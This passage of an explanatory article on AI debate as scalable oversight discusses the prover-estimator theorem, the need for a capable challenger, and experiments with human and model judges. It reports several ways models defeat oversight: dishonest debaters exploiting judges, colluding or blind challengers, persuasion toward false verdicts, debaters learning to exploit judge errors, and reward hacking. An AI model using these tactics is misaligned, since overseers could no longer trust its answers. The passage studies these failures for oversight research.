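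The theorem needs this condition because the estimator's defence against obfuscation also works against some honest provers. Suppose an honest prover offers ten true subclaims, all of them necessary for the conclusion. A dishonest estimator can again say that the conclusion is false and give each subclaim a 90 per cent chance. Its verdict is completely wrong, but no subclaim's probability is off by more than 10 points, so the prover gains little by exposing any one of them. These are the same answers the estimator gave in the obfuscated case, so the protocol can't distinguish a sound but fragile argument from a false one. It rewards neither, much as a sound protocol abstains when two worlds look the same.

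Stable arguments also make training more practical. Consider a debate of ten rounds with four subclaims in each. If every subclaim is necessary, the argument has 4¹⁰, or about a million, endpoints, and an estimator that guesses would find a single hidden flaw about once in a million debates. If instead all four subclaims are true but any two would be enough, the conclusion is overturned only when at least three fail. Then ρ is 4/3, and a useful training signal appears after on the order of (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18, debates.

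The main objection is that many correct arguments are fragile. A mathematical proof usually fails if any step does, so an honest prover may lose even when both sides know the theorem is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use this form of debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. It is unclear how many important claims fall into neither group.

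The bound on the estimator's computing power also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. Going from four to ten multiplies the bound by more than 600,000. The guarantee applies to average payoffs over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but it constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which take too much computation to obtain. Developers would have to find the estimator by training instead. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the definition above is theirs.

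### Why the fixed-round limit does not bind debate

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that in very large networks with few short loops, no sound local protocol with a fixed number of rounds leaves a smaller share of claims unresolved than logical forcing. In a debate, a judge can settle a claim about a million steps by checking one. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the protocol is local and sound. Debate is not local, and it is sound only if the challenger plays well.

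In the theorem, an agent learns only from within a fixed distance, whereas both debaters can examine the entire calculation. The challenger's 20 choices can lead the judge to any of the 1,048,576 steps. If each step had its own agent in a row, and each round widened an agent's view by two links, information would need about half a million rounds to travel from one end to the other.

The route to the disputed step also adapts to the argument, because the challenger chooses each half after seeing the claimant's latest midpoint. The judge follows only one of about a million possible routes. In a network, by contrast, the structure determines which agents are within three rounds of a given agent before any of them sends a message.

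The number of rounds matters less than these two differences. Halving needs one more round each time the calculation doubles in length, while cross-examination needs a single exchange at any length. Both work because a party that has seen the whole calculation decides where the judge looks.

In return, the judge has to depend on the challenger. Checking the last step gives the judge direct evidence about that step only. The judge would see the same evidence if the claimant had made an error elsewhere and the challenger had missed it, so by the argument from two worlds, the check alone can't soundly certify the result. The judge must also assume that the challenger could have found any error and had a reason to expose it. This assumption fails if the challenger is too weak, if it runs on the same model as the claimant and shares its blind spot, or if the two cooperate. The judge would then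 certify a false result, and the transcript might show no sign of the error.

If the challenger names a passage of the contract and the judge can see that it is bad, the judge can certify that the contract is unacceptable, whatever the challenger's motives, though the other 9,999 passages stay unresolved. If the challenger raises no objection, the judge can accept all 10,000 passages, but only by trusting the challenger's skill and incentives.

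Debate also can't supply evidence that neither debater has. If two debaters had only the evidence in the two-lemma example, they couldn't determine which lemma is invalid, however well they argued. If each debater could see only the claims within a fixed distance, neither could point the judge to a flaw beyond that distance.

### People and language models as judges

In experiments, debate has helped judges most when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Some of the benefit therefore comes from passing on evidence rather than from better checking.

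Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges on a task that involved no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. In a comparison condition, a single copy argued for one statement, which could be the false one, and the judge could ask it questions. The experiments involved 507 people and several language models.

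| Judges and condition | Correct before, % | Correct after, % | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| People, single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 |
| People, debate, then a related question | 50.6 | 58.4 | 1.0 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 79.0 | 0.068 |

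The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the condition had no effect. Debate helped people, but the improvement is less impressive than it looks because they started below chance. Guessing at random would have raised their accuracy from 41 to 50 per cent, so after the debate they were less than 8 points better than chance. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain their low initial accuracy. The result for related questions is too uncertain to show that what people learned carried over.

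Language models gained in some settings and lost in others. When several copies of one model discussed their verdicts after a debate, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs. The opposite happened in panels that mixed different models.

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions that predict when debate helps a language model. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for it. A second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows the gain over a version with no critic, measured in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong solutions.

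| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone, % | Judge solves alone, % | Gain from critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |

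The two small differences are within chance variation. In both of those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objection without checking it. In the other three, the critic was better than the judge, and the judge checked the critic's objections. The share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected barely changed. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the theory, which requires a challenger that can find the error and a judge that checks it.

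Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single critique gave most of the benefit, just as one objection is enough in cross-examination.

### Fact checks and persuasive debaters

Letting a judge check a few facts can make its verdicts worse. In a small experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented continents, with one copy defending a wrong answer. Only the debaters had a description of the continents, but the judge could ask another model whether the description supported particular statements. When the judge was also Llama 3.3 70B, the dishonest debater won 1.9 per cent of 318 debates without checks, 8.8 per cent with one check, 9.4 per cent with two and 5.3 per cent with five. It won none of 39 debates with twenty checks. A smaller judge, Llama 3 8B, did worse throughout, and its error rate rose from 18.6 per cent without checks to 26.1 per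 cent with two.

The decline came from two kinds of mistake. Sometimes the judge checked a true statement by the honest debater, and the other model wrongly reported that the description contradicted it. At other times, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as support for the wrong answer. The halving protocol avoids the second mistake because the debate narrows the dispute to a step that decides it before the judge checks anything. Here, the judge had to choose what to check and interpret the result.

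Debaters can also win by persuading the judge of something false. In *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues asked pairs of models to find errors in answers by GPT-4. In the competitive version, the models defended opposite verdicts, and some misread the task's requirements, made overconfident claims or turned to side issues to win. In the collaborative version, each model pointed out what the other had missed, quoted its evidence and named a possible weakness in its own case. A model then judged the transcript.

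The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini working alone and for a debate in which it was both judge and first debater, with Llama 3.1 70B as the second debater. It restates the published scores as two more familiar figures, the share of faulty answers that the judge flagged and the share of its flags that were right.

| Task | Method | Faulty answers flagged, % | Flags that were right, % |
|---|---|---|---|
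| Writing maths problems | One model | 98 | 66 |
| | Competitive | 66 | 68 |
| | Collaborative | 100 | 64 |
| Checking facts | One model | 88 | 66 |
| | Competitive | 61 | 72 |
| | Collaborative | 94 | 63 |
| Recognizing unanswerable questions | One model | 78 | 64 |
| | Competitive | 39 | 71 |
| | Collaborative | 90 | 65 |

Competition between the debaters made the judge miss many more errors. Collaboration helped it catch more errors than a single model did, but mainly because the judge objected more often, and about a third of its objections were wrong. A team could use such objections to decide what to examine next, but not to certify that an answer is faulty.

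These results don't show that opposed debaters are always worse. In the competitive version, one model had to argue for a verdict that might be false. The critic in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues could agree with the proposer, and it helped the judge reject wrong answers in three of the five pairs.

### What debaters learn in training

The theorems describe what debaters gain by playing well, but they don't show that training will produce debaters who do. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models on prover-estimator debate. Both roles started from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and the debates were about multiple-choice questions on long passages. A stronger model judged the last subclaim of each debate. Training rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities and the prover for exposing inaccurate ones.

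Neither the estimator nor the prover improved reliably. Over as many as 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60 per cent, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover hardly changed from the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In one debate, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent throughout, even though it had access to the passage.

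Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't match what this kind of training can learn, and they argue that scale alone doesn't explain the problem. But they also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable judging among the likely causes. The prover barely changed in training, so it gives little evidence of how the incentives would affect a more capable one. The debates also contained no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the experiment did not test the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

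Other training experiments have had more success. Carro and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues (2026) found less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) after debate training than after ordinary training with AI feedback. They also report that Wells and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning with a weaker model as judge, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The theorems don't rule this out, because they assume the judge's final check is correct.
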